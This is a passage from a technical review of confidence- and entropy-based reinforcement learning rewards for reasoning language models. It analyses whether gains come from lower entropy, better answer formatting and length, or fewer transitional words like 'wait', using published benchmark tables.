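| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.5 | 63.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.5 | 78.0 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 75.9 | 78.5 | 2.6 |

Concentrating the distribution raised accuracy without any training, and it helped base models more than instruction-tuned ones. The difference is large for the 70-billion-parameter models but only 4.5 points for the smaller pair, about the size of the uncertainty Yang and colleagues give for each score.

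This is good evidence for the first two premises when a model samples its answers. But it can't explain the results in *No Free Lunch*, because those scores come from greedy decoding, which doesn't use temperature.

### What the entropy-performance formula predicts

Zhang and colleagues also cite an empirical formula from *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, which relates accuracy $R$ to policy entropy $H$:

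$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each training run. As entropy falls to zero, accuracy rises to a ceiling of $b-a$. A model that starts at entropy $H_0$ can therefore gain at most

$$(b-a)-(b-a\,e^{H_0})=a\,(e^{H_0}-1)$$

This is $1.25a$ for the base model's 0.812 nats and $0.46a$ for the tuned model's 0.377. If $a$ were the same for both, the tuned model could gain a little over a third as much as the base model.

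That supports the idea of smaller gains, but it doesn't fit the scores. The base model gained 5.9 points on MATH500 by step 20, so $a$ must be at least 4.7 points, its value if the model had no entropy left by then. By the time the tuned model's entropy runs out, it should then gain at least 2.2 points on MATH500 and, by the same calculation, at least 4.7 on GSM8K. Its scores instead fell on both tests, which the formula can't produce, because any fall in entropy raises accuracy when $a$ is positive.

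The formula also fits poorly with the blending experiment. It allows a gain of $0.63a$ for the 0.15 blend and $0.55a$, only about 13% less, for the 0.20 blend, but Zhang and colleagues report a gain for one and almost none for the other.

These failures may only mean that the formula doesn't apply to confidence rewards. It was fitted to runs with labelled rewards and no penalty for drifting from the original model, using 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It fitted those runs very well. For Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement.

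With labelled rewards, however, entropy falls as the model learns which responses are rewarded. A confidence reward lowers entropy whether or not the model learns anything useful, so a curve from training with labelled rewards may not hold for training with confidence rewards. The curve's constants also depend on the model and the training data, though they hardly changed between three reinforcement-learning algorithms. Using the same value of $a$ for a base model and its tuned version is therefore an assumption.

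The team found that the same type of curve fits Qwen2.5 instruct models trained on mathematics. This suggests that when the reward depends on correct answers, tuned models can still improve as their entropy falls, which is a problem for the second premise. Low entropy may reduce the possible gain, but it doesn't explain why a confidence reward produces none.

The team also did not conclude that lower entropy is desirable in itself. They proposed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrict updates to the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy, and reported higher accuracy with more entropy left. In a later comparison, *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Clip-Cov had the best average over five tests among 3-billion-parameter models (27.75%), and KL-Cov had the best among 7-billion-parameter models (35.72%). But the rankings didn't follow entropy overall, and keeping more of it didn't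 consistently help. The formula describes how accuracy and entropy change together within a run, but it is poor at predicting the effect of changing entropy deliberately.

### Entropy in other base and tuned models

The third premise has good independent support. Yang and colleagues measure a "branching factor", which is $e$ raised to the average entropy per token and can be read as the number of plausible next tokens at a typical position. Zhang and colleagues' entropies correspond to branching factors of 2.3 for the base model and 1.5 for the tuned one. In experiments mainly on Llama 2 and Llama 3, Yang and colleagues found that tuning usually made the branching factor two to five times smaller, and sometimes cut it from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. They report similar patterns in Qwen models.

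The entropy gap between base and tuned models can be much smaller on reasoning tasks. On the science and mathematics questions, at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.35 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.31 for its Instruct version. That is a gap of 0.03 nats, compared with 0.44 between Zhang and colleagues' two models. The lower temperature explains part of the smaller gap, since it reduces entropy in both models. Still, how much entropy a base model has for tuning to remove depends on the task and on how the model samples.

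Average entropy also depends on response length. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls as a response gets longer, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. A model that writes longer responses can therefore have a lower average entropy even if its entropy is no lower at any given position, so blending could also change the entropy figures by changing response length.

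Much of the extra entropy in base models may have little to do with solving problems. Yang and colleagues had Llama-3-70B, a base model, write most of each response, but the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a word whenever the base model's confidence was low. Most of these words came early, and afterwards the base model's branching factor fell towards that of a tuned model, so a few assistant-style words were enough to lower it without changing the model's weights. If the same is true of Qwen2.5-3B, some of the uncertainty that a confidence reward removes is about what kind of text to write, and instruction tuning has already removed that uncertainty from a tuned model.

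Different kinds of tuning remove different amounts of entropy. In one public series of models that Yang and colleagues tested on story writing, training on written examples lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Further training on human preferences lowered it only to about 2.17, so the written examples accounted for about 90% of the total fall. In another series, the split depended on the size of the model. These results make the coding gains of Eurus-2-7B-SFT harder to explain by high entropy, because its developers had already tuned it on written examples. But stories are very different from code, and we can't infer that model's entropy from these measurements.

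### Whether confidence is a better guide in tuned models

The first premise also assumes that a more certain model is more accurate. Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, prove that it need not be. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and two wrong answers 0.3 each. After another step of reasoning, the correct answer has 0.2 and the wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.1. The entropy over answers has fallen from 1.09 to 0.80 nats, while the probability of the correct answer has halved.

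They therefore state the missing condition separately. When a reasoning step lowers the entropy over answers, the probability of a correct answer must rise on average. They tested this on 16 open models and four question sets, including GSM8K and MATH. In base models, falling entropy did not reliably indicate progress towards the correct answer. The link was generally stronger in tuned and RL-trained models, and a controlled fine-tuning experiment showed the link emerging during supervised training. It could weaken again when the questions were too hard for the model.

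This complicates the low-entropy explanation. If confidence is a better guide to correctness in tuned models, each unit of entropy they lose should bring more benefit than it does in a base model. For the explanation to hold, their shortage of entropy would have to outweigh that advantage. The comparison isn't exact, because Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues measure uncertainty about the final answer as a model reasons, whereas RLIF changes the model's weights and rewards confidence in every token. Even if a tuned model's confidence in its answer is a good guide to correctness, the model could still learn to raise its reward by writing more predictable text.

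## What the early gain consists of: answer format and response length

Base models may gain because they learn to finish their responses and box their answers, which tuned models already do. The trials so far don't rule out this alternative to the low-entropy explanation, and counts that Zhang and colleagues published for one base model support it.

### Right answers and boxed answers

The counts sort Qwen2.5-3B's responses on MATH500 by whether the answer was right and whether the response had the required format, with the final answer in a box. They match the scores from the self-certainty run:

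| Responses | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, right format | 169 | 204 | 233 |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | 36 | 2 | 2 |
| All right answers | 291 | 289 | 261 |
| All wrong format | 67 | 3 | 2 |

In the first 20 training steps, the number of right answers in the right format rose by 28 and the number in the wrong format fell by 30, so the total number of right answers hardly changed. If the base model had boxed every right answer it reached, it would have scored 58.7%, and the trained model's best published score was 58.3%. The whole gain is therefore about as large as the score the base model had been losing to bad formatting. These figures are totals, so the model may have solved different problems before and after training.

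The totals for step 40, in the last column, appear to be swapped. Zhang and colleagues print 235 right answers and 261 wrong ones, and cite the fall from 291 to 235 right answers as evidence that reasoning gets worse. But the cells in their table add up to 261 right and 235 wrong, and 261 out of 496 is 52.6%, the score they report for that step.

With the correction, the model lost 30 right answers by step 40 instead of 56. This drop of 6.0 percentage points is a little under two standard errors by the rough formula used earlier, compared with about three and a half for the printed figure. The evidence for lost reasoning at step 40 is therefore only suggestive, but it gets stronger with more training. If the format stayed nearly perfect, the published score at step 80 means about 225 right answers. That is 66 fewer than at the start, a drop of more than four standard errors. Bad formatting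 can't explain this decline, since formatting errors had almost disappeared by step 20.

The count of 291 may be too high, because Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they recognized a right answer in a badly formatted response. If a program searched the whole text for the correct number, it could have credited a number that the model mentioned and then rejected. Reading those 31 responses would show whether this happened. In the extreme case where none of the 31 was a real answer, the model would have improved from 260 right answers to 289.

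The other problem, which works in the opposite direction, is that some of the 36 responses with a wrong answer and a wrong format may have been unfinished. Once the model learned to finish them, some should have become right and raised the total number of right answers. The total didn't rise, so the model may already have been losing right answers on other questions by step 20.

### The tuned model without a formatting gain

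Counting the base model's unboxed right answers at the start also changes how it compares with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. These are the changes in MATH500 score since the start of self-certainty training, in percentage points:

| Model | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, as published | +5.9 | +0.2 | −2.8 | −7.0 |
| Base, with a starting score of 58.7% | −0.4 | −6.1 | −9.1 | −13.3 |
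| Instruct, as published | −1.5 | −4.5 | −10.2 | −14.0 |

After this adjustment, the two models decline almost identically, never differing by more than 1.6 points, although the base model probably started with about twice the entropy. On this test, format could therefore explain the entire contrast between the base model's gain and the tuned model's loss. Both models lose right answers, but better formatting hides the base model's loss for about the first 20 steps.

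This comparison assumes that the Instruct model boxed nearly all its right answers from the beginning. That is plausible for a model trained to follow requests, but Zhang and colleagues give format counts only for the base model. The comparison also rests on one run per model and one test. Format counts for the Instruct model and for the blends of the two models would help test the format explanation. If it is right, the blends that gained should have started with many badly formatted responses, and the blend at a merge ratio of 0.20 should have started with few.

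### How a length limit turns shorter responses into higher scores

On MATH500, the test program cuts off each response at 3,072 tokens and then looks for a boxed answer, so a model can raise its score just by writing less.

Suppose a model would solve five problems correctly if it could finish its responses, which would be 1,200, 2,000, 2,800, 3,400 and 4,000 tokens long. Only the first three fit within the token limit, so it scores 60%. If training shortens every response by a quarter, the longest is 3,000 tokens, so all five fit and the score rises to 100% without any improvement in the model's mathematics.

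Zhang and colleagues explain the early gain this way, but their examples of responses reaching the length limit come from Qwen3-1.7B, while the format counts come from Qwen2.5-3B. They don't report how many of the 67 badly formatted responses reached the limit and how many ended normally without a boxed answer.

Retesting every checkpoint with a much higher length limit would separate these cases. Responses whose only problem was length would then finish and score, so the early gain should shrink. The higher limit wouldn't help responses that had finished without a boxed answer, or ones that were repeating themselves and would never finish.

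It is less obvious why a confidence reward would teach a model to finish its response. The three rewards don't directly favour short responses. A boxed answer mostly repeats a number the model has just worked out, so it is predictable and could raise the average confidence. But a response stuck in a loop is also very predictable, so we might expect the same rewards to encourage loops.

### Raising entropy also raised scores

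If the early gain comes from finishing and boxing, lowering entropy may not be the only way to get it. An experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, supports this. They trained models on a single problem, the question about wind pressure on a sail, copied 128 times to fill a batch. Their full training loss has three parts:

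$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}+\alpha H,\qquad \alpha=-0.001$$

The first term uses the labelled reward, the second penalizes drift from the original model, and $H$ is the average entropy per token. Training minimizes the loss and $\alpha$ is negative, so the last term pushes entropy up, whereas the direct entropy loss used by Agarwal and colleagues pushes it down.

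Wang and colleagues then removed everything except the entropy term, so the models had neither a reward nor a correct answer to learn from. Scores still rose at first:

| Model | Steps | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | Six-test average before | Six-test average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20 | 36.0 | 63.4 | 17.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4 | 51.0 | 57.2 | 22.4 | 25.0 |
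| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10 | 40.8 | 47.8 | 17.5 | 19.5 |

Each of these steps contains eight gradient updates, so the step numbers aren't comparable with those in *No Free Lunch*. The gains were brief. With more training, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose so high that it wrote random text, and its score fell to zero. This rise in entropy confirms the direction of the entropy term.

The 27.4-point gain of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is slightly inflated because the training program saves models at a higher numerical precision than the downloaded original. This alone raised the untrained model's score from 36.0% to 39.6%. A run with every part of the loss removed scored at most 39.8%, and the gain over that baseline is 23.6 points.

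Tianle Wang, of the CityU Miao Lab, repeated the experiment with the original code and got nearly the same result, a rise from 39.8% to 63.8% at step 60. The test temperature did not explain the gain, because the model scored higher with greedy decoding than at a temperature of 0.6 at different stages of training. The entropy term must therefore have changed which tokens were most probable, as the confidence rewards did in *No Free Lunch*.

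### What a format reward achieves on the same model

Wang and colleagues suspected that the entropy term worked by fixing the format, but left a rigorous test to later work. Their best evidence comes from a separate run with a reward that checks only whether a program can extract a final answer. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500 were:

| Training | Score | Responses with a box |
|---|---|---|
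| None | 36.0 | 60% |
| Entropy term alone, one problem | 63.4 | not reported |
| Format reward, 1,209 problems | 65.0 | 94% |
| Labelled reward, 1,209 problems | 73.6 | 100% |

The entropy term and the format reward reach almost the same score. Each of Zhang and colleagues' three confidence rewards also brought this model to between 61.9% and 66.8% by step 20, although it started higher under their prompt, at 53.2%. Training therefore reaches about the same score whether it raises entropy, lowers it or ignores it.

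At the start, 60% of responses had a boxed answer and the score was 36.0%, so about 60% of the boxed answers were right. If the model had finished the remaining responses with the same accuracy, it would also have scored about 60%. This estimate may be somewhat high, because the unfinished problems could be harder.

This model's format problems go beyond failing to box its answers. Wang and colleagues had another language model, QwQ-32B, look for a correct answer anywhere in each response, boxed or not. It found one in 35.8% of the untrained model's responses, almost the same as the ordinary score of 36.0%, so the responses without a box contained almost no correct answers. About 40% of the untrained model's responses ended in repetition. In one, the model copied out the question and then wrote "Highlight" repeatedly without attempting a solution.

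Qwen2.5-3B had a different problem, since nearly half of its badly formatted responses were counted as right. A model that stops looping will give more right answers in any format, even if it could already solve those problems. More right answers are therefore weak evidence of better reasoning when many of the original responses were unfinished.

Training with correct answers taught models more than how to format and finish a response. The model trained with the labelled reward scored 8.6 points higher on MATH500 than the one trained with the format reward, and 7.2 points higher on average across six tests. When Wang and colleagues used a labelled reward on a single problem, scores on several tests also kept rising after the share of boxed answers had levelled off.

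A worked example in the prompt can produce much of the gain without any training. Adding the wind-pressure problem and a solution written by the model raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 59.0%. The gain depends on the example, though, since the score was only 34.6% with the first of Qwen's own worked examples.

The larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B shows a similar pattern. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a reward for including the box command raised its MATH-500 score by 19.8 points, compared with 24.6 for a labelled reward and 15.8 for random rewards. Wu, Zhang and colleagues caution that such surprising gains appear mainly in Qwen2.5 models on a few well-known tests, so they may be weak evidence about other base models.

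### What it means that opposite changes both help

Early in training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained about as much when its entropy was raised as when it was lowered. Lower entropy therefore can't be necessary for this model's early gain, although the low-entropy explanation credits it for the benefit of confidence rewards. Supposing that each model has an ideal entropy level doesn't explain the result either, because a model should then gain only when its entropy moves toward that level.

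The two sets of experiments used different prompts, so the model's starting entropy may have differed between them. The effect of changing entropy could also depend on where in the response it changes. Raising it could help a model leave a loop, and lowering it could make a model more likely to box its answer once it has one. Both kinds of training would then remove the same faults while moving average entropy in opposite directions. Publishing the share of finished and boxed responses for each would show whether this happened.

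The gains were also short-lived in both directions, except in the confidence-reward runs on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. This makes sense if the runs had a limited number of formatting errors to fix. Once those are gone, better formatting can't raise the score further, but the loss or reward keeps pushing entropy the same way. The gain would then stop when nearly all responses are finished and boxed, whatever the entropy is. For Qwen2.5-3B, this had happened by step 20.

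The Llama result fits this account less well. Only about 2% of the tuned model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's MATH500 responses ended in repetition, yet raising its entropy added 7.0 points. Breaking loops could explain at most about two of those points. The rest could come from fixing other formatting errors, from chance (the gain is a little over two standard errors) or from a real benefit of higher entropy in a tuned model. Training the same model with a format reward would help distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues ran that comparison only for Qwen models.

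## Transitional and reflective words: counts and suppression experiments

Better formatting can explain the initial rise in Qwen2.5-3B's MATH500 score, but not the later drop in correct answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute both to a decline in transitional words, such as "but" and "wait". Models tend to be uncertain about the next token when they write these words, so a reward for confident continuations makes the words rarer. They argue that this first corrects the model's underconfidence, so it stops hesitating and boxes its answer in time. Later, they argue, it makes the model overconfident, so it stops checking its work.

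Transitional and reflective words become rarer, and other measurements confirm that models are often uncertain where they write them. The evidence that losing these words causes the later decline is much weaker.

### The 14 words and their frequencies

Zhang and colleagues counted 14 words: but, however, wait, suppose, assume, if, let, check, unless, perhaps, maybe, might, alternatively and recall. They chose them by looking at the entropy and meaning of all the words in the models' output, but give no entropy cut-off, so the choice was partly a matter of judgement. Some of these words often don't express doubt, as when a solution starts with "Let x be the number of apples".

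These are the frequencies in responses to MATH500, with self-certainty as the reward:

| Model | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 60% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 37% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.053 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 17% |

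Zhang and colleagues don't define the frequency, but it is presumably a share of all words or tokens. If it is a share of tokens, a 3,000-token response from the untrained Qwen3-1.7B would contain about 160 of these words, and a 400-token response from Qwen2.5-3B only about three.

Those three were probably not signs of rechecking. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), a study of where reasoning models get the word "wait", reports that descendants of Qwen2.5-32B use it only after training on written reasoning traces. If the smaller Qwen2.5 models are similar, most of the words counted in Qwen2.5-3B would be ordinary ones such as "let" and "if". Counting each word separately would test this.

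### Comparing the frequencies with the scores

In the first 20 steps, the frequency of transitional words fell by 43% in Qwen2.5-3B and by 40% in its Instruct version. Both percentages are rough because of rounding, but nothing suggests that the two models differed much. Yet the base model gained 5.9 points on MATH500, while the Instruct model lost 1.5. The loss of transitional words therefore can't by itself explain why only the base model improved. It must also have had problems that the change could fix, such as unboxed answers. Excessive doubt probably didn't cause its formatting errors, since it rarely used these words.

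The later decline doesn't closely follow the frequencies either. In Qwen3-4B, the frequency hardly changed after step 20, but the MATH500 score fell from 57.1% to 52.2% by step 40 and then stayed there. That drop is only about one and a half standard errors. The evidence from Qwen2.5-3B is a little stronger. Its frequency was 0.003 at both steps 40 and 80, while its score fell by 7.2 points, which is more than two standard errors.

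There is also no sign of a frequency below which accuracy starts to fall. At a frequency of 0.003, the base model scored 52.6% at one check and 45.4% at another, and the Instruct model scored 62.1% and 59.1%.

### One problem at three stages of training

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their explanation with sample responses from Qwen3-1.7B. In one problem, the model must find the remainder when a degree-ten polynomial $f(x)$ is divided by $x^2-1$. The coefficients of $f(x)$, from the highest power down, are 1, 5, −8, 7, −1, −12, 4, −8, 12, −5 and −5. Since $x^2$ leaves a remainder of 1, every even power of $x$ becomes 1 and every odd power becomes $x$. The coefficients of the even powers, including the constant, sum to 3, and those of the odd powers sum to −13, so the answer is $-13x+3$.

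Before RLIF, the model reaches this answer after about 2,800 tokens. It then considers whether to write it as $3-13x$ instead, confirms the result at $x=1$ and $x=-1$, and goes back to considering how to write it. The response hits the length limit without a boxed answer.

By step 40, the response is short and correct. The model writes the remainder as $ax+b$ and calculates $f(1)=-10$ and $f(-1)=16$. This gives $a+b=-10$ and $-a+b=16$, so $a=-13$ and $b=3$.

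At step 80, the model reduces the powers correctly and collects the odd terms as $5x+7x-12x-8x-5x$. But it gives their sum as $-5x$, which is the sum without the $-8x$, and boxes $-5x+3$. Substituting $x=1$ would have exposed the mistake, because $-5x+3$ gives $-2$, while $f(1)$ is $-10$.

The first two responses are a good example of needless doubt disappearing. The last two are a less convincing example of lost checking, because the correct response at step 40 doesn't check its answer either. It contains only one of the 14 words, "let", and the wrong response, which contains none, differs from it by an arithmetic slip.

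Another sample asks for the smallest rotation that maps a regular pentagon onto itself. The step-40 model finds 72 degrees, verifies it in two ways and boxes the answer, while the untrained model goes back and forth between 72 and 360 until it reaches its length limit. So the model still did some rechecking after 40 steps, but a single mistake at step 80 can't show that it had stopped by then.

These samples also come from training with the token-entropy reward, while the word counts come from training with self-certainty. In the token-entropy run, the model still scored 11.5 points higher on MATH500 at step 80, when it was supposedly overconfident, than before training, when it was underconfident.

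### Two uses of "wait"

A total count of these words doesn't distinguish useful doubt from useless doubt. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates them by looking for where in a response the probability of the answer jumps. A "wait" before the jump typically extends or reconsiders the reasoning, which the paper calls "rethink". A "wait" after the jump usually introduces another check or a restatement, which it calls "recall".

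In the hesitant response about the remainder, all the quoted doubt comes after the right answer, so removing it would only shorten the response. The explanation based on transitional words would be stronger if training removed such doubt first and useful doubt later. Sorting the words at each checkpoint by whether they come before or after the right answer could show whether it does.

A model that writes "wait" more often isn't necessarily checking its work better. *Inherited, Not Invented* follows the open model OLMo-3 through reinforcement learning that starts from its base version. On one MATH-500 problem that the model solved at all three stages examined, its uses of "wait" rose from 10 to 16 and then to 36, although the last response was only about a quarter longer than the first. The base model used the word to question a result, but by the end of training the model also used it before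 restating values that were already correct.

### Uncertain positions and the words found there

The claim that transitional words have high entropy comes from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). They had Qwen3-8B answer AIME questions in thinking mode and measured the entropy at more than a million token positions. About half had entropy below 0.01 nats, and a fifth were above 0.672. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "unless", "suppose" and "assume", as well as "thus", "since" and "because". Word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas made up most of the lowest-entropy tokens. The team calls the high-entropy positions "forks" because the token chosen there can change the direction of the reasoning.

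Entropy describes the whole distribution over words at a position, so high entropy alone doesn't imply that a confidence reward will suppress a particular word there. If "wait" has a probability of 0.6 at some position and "so" has 0.4, sharpening that distribution makes "wait" more common. Word counts are therefore needed to check whether a word is suppressed.

The 14 words also cover only some of the forks. Their frequency in Qwen3-1.7B's responses is 0.054, so even if every one appeared at a fork, they would fill only about a quarter of the most uncertain fifth of positions. This comparison is rough because it combines two models and two sets of questions, but it suggests that a confidence reward could damage many choices between approaches without affecting the word counts.

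Wang, Yu and colleagues tested whether uncertainty at forks is useful by changing the sampling temperature only at forks, then only elsewhere. Lowering the temperature at forks reduced AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at forks worked much better than raising it elsewhere, which could make the model write nonsense. This is direct evidence that removing uncertainty at forks can hurt a model when it samples its answers. But the experiment didn't isolate transitional words, and its result doesn't carry over to the greedy decoding that Zhang and colleagues used.

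The team also ran reinforcement learning with labelled rewards on three base models, updating them either on every token or only on the most uncertain fifth. The AIME 2025 scores were:

| Base model | All tokens | Most uncertain fifth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4 | 26.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 42.9 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.6 | 56.7 | 11.0 |

Training only on the other 80% of tokens did substantially worse, which suggests that most of what a model learns from labelled rewards concerns the forks. But the advantage of training on forks alone almost vanishes at 8 billion parameters, so it may not matter for a 3-billion-parameter model.

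After 1,360 steps of training Qwen3-14B with labelled rewards, 87% of the most uncertain positions were the same as in the base model, and positions that started with higher entropy tended to gain more of it. A confidence reward pushes entropy down instead, and is computed without information about which choice at an uncertain position leads to a correct answer.

### Banning the words

A more direct test is to stop a model from writing these words without changing its weights. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) did this with a method called NoWait in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They ran the reasoning model QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025 and built a list of 17 frequent words. Six are also on Zhang and colleagues' list: "wait", "but", "however", "check", "maybe" and "alternatively". Others include "hmm", "verify" and "again". During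 generation, a program gives every token containing a listed word a large negative logit, so the model almost never picks it. The team removed false matches by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

These are the accuracies without and with the ban, averaged over five runs:

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 |
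| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 |

Accuracy rose by 1.2 points on average, and responses became 13% to 31% shorter. Losing the words did these models no clear harm.

One reason is that a model can check its work without these words. In one example with the words banned, Qwen3-32B still discards a false solution and tests the remaining one in both original equations, but leaves out the repeated derivations of the same algebra. A low count of "wait" and "check" therefore doesn't prove that a model has stopped checking. Cutting out the reasoning itself was much more harmful. When the team prompted QwQ-32B to skip its thinking, its AIME 2025 score fell from 66.7% to 40.0%, although this test also had a smaller token budget.

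Wang, Feng and colleagues found that the ban did hurt three smaller models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which had learned to reason by training on larger models' responses (distillation). Their losses on AMC 2023 were similar to Qwen3-32B's, but they lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025, which are harder tests. The team attributes this to distillation and suggests that distilled models depend on the form of the reasoning they copied. But the three models are also smaller than Qwen3-32B, so size could be the reason. Scores also fell on visual tasks. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, for example, dropped from 34.8% to 27.5% on a set of image-based reasoning problems. The abstract's claim that the method doesn't compromise the models' usefulness is therefore too broad.

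The results for small models are the most relevant to RLIF, because Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B too. Completely banning 17 words lowered that model's AMC 2023 score only slightly, so a 17% fall in the frequency of 14 words is unlikely to have caused its 6.9-point loss on MATH500 when self-certainty was the reward. A drop on AIME 2025 would fit that explanation better, since the ban lowered scores most there. But after the self-certainty training, the model went from 13 to 10 correct answers out of 26 on AIME 2025, a change too small to be strong evidence.

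Banning words is an imperfect substitute for training because it leaves the rest of the model's behavior unchanged, but it could still test Zhang and colleagues' explanation on instruction-tuned models. If banning the 14 words in the untrained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct lowered its MATH500 score by close to the 14 points it lost in training, the explanation would look much stronger. Researchers could also raise the words' logits in the model from step 80 and see whether accuracy recovers.

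### Minimizing entropy in reasoning models

Experiments from 2026 provide a closer look at what entropy rewards do to reflective words. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled reasoning model, on 7,000 difficult mathematics problems. Their method rewards a downward trend in entropy over a response instead of a low average. With $H_t$ for the entropy at reasoning step $t$, the reward is

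$$S_t=0.9\,S_{t-1}+(H_{t-1}-H_t),\qquad R_{\text{entropy}}=\sum_{t=2}^{T}S_t,\qquad S_1=0$$

Each fall in entropy contributes to later values of $S_t$, so early falls count the most. In a response with ten steps, a fall between the first two has about six times the weight of an equal fall between the last two. Only correct responses receive this reward, and every incorrect response scores −1.

They compared the full method with a reward for low average entropy, and with the trend reward given regardless of correctness:

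| Reward | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA | Tokens per MATH500 response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 80.0 | 43.3 | 85.0 | 24.2 | 4,200 |
| Low average entropy | 80.0 | 43.3 | about 88 | 38.3 | 1,300 |
| Entropy trend, correct responses only | 87.5 | 56.7 | 90.6 | 37.4 | 1,500 |
| Entropy trend, any response | 65.0 | 23.3 | 78.6 | 29.8 | 700 |

The approximate MATH500 score follows from the combined score that they publish for accuracy and length.

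Minimizing average entropy made words such as "wait", "but" and "check" far rarer but didn't change accuracy on AMC and AIME. So even a distilled model can use far fewer reflective words without losing accuracy. The gain on GPQA probably comes partly from more responses finishing within the 16,384-token limit, since the untrained model averaged 11,300 tokens and scored below chance on that benchmark.

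Xiong and colleagues don't make clear whether this run also rewarded correct answers. It probably did, since they describe removing the correctness reward as a separate experiment. If so, the run shows the effect of minimizing entropy alongside a labelled reward, unlike in RLIF.

The last row of the table is closer to RLIF, because its reward doesn't depend on knowing the correct answers. That reward lowered scores on all three mathematics tests, by 15.0 points on AMC, 20.0 on AIME and 6.4 on MATH500. The MATH500 loss is more than two and a half standard errors. All three scores rose when the same trend reward was applied only to correct responses. So in this experiment, shorter and more confident reasoning helped only when the reward also required a correct answer.

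Xiong and colleagues suggest that their full method did better than minimizing average entropy because it preserved a moderate amount of self-checking. They did count more reflective words with the full method. But it solved just three more problems on AMC and four more on AIME, and the two rewards could have changed other things besides the number of reflective words.

Studies of PEAR, an earlier method that penalizes entropy during reasoning, have produced conflicting results. Xiong and colleagues report that it raised Qwen3-4B's AIME 2024 score from 53.3% to 70.0%. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *ERR+* that it lowered the same model's score from 56.7% to 33.3%. The test has 30 problems, so these changes amount to five more correct answers in the first study and seven fewer in the second. Responses shortened by similar amounts, 15% and 13%, so shorter reasoning can't explain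 the difference.

The training questions might explain why the two studies' results differ. Xiong and colleagues trained the model on hard problems, while Jiang and colleagues used the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Brief, confident reasoning is usually enough for GSM8K, and a model that learns it there may also use it on AIME problems that need more exploration. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also decoded differently, one greedily and the other by sampling.

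Jiang and colleagues also found that entropy falls more often and more sharply in correct responses to AIME 2024 than in incorrect ones, so uncertainty may be useful when the model later resolves it. They rewarded correct responses for such falls without penalizing high entropy itself. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, this raised the average over five tests from 63.0% to 66.8%, compared with 64.2% for a labelled reward alone and 63.6% for PEAR. Some of this lead may come from reporting the best run. For a version of the method that also rewards brevity, they published the best of four runs, which scored 68.4%, although the average was 66.1%.

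## Experiments that change the reward, and where the gains then stop

Several teams tried new rewards in 2026, and one reward improved an instruction-tuned model that self-certainty had barely helped. Low starting entropy therefore can't fully explain why tuned models fail to improve, because a model starts with the same entropy whichever reward it gets. The new rewards also delayed the later fall in scores, but most of the runs were too short to show whether they prevented it.

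### How Selective Internal Feedback picks responses

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* introduces a method called SIF, which still uses self-certainty but compares responses differently. A single average can hide a few very uncertain passages behind a lot of predictable text, so SIF compares responses at ten levels of certainty:

1. Sample eight responses to a question and leave out any shorter than 550 tokens.
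2. Sort each response's tokens from most to least certain, ignoring their order in the text.
3. Take ten windows of 100 tokens, spread evenly from the top of this ranking to the bottom, and average the self-certainty in each.
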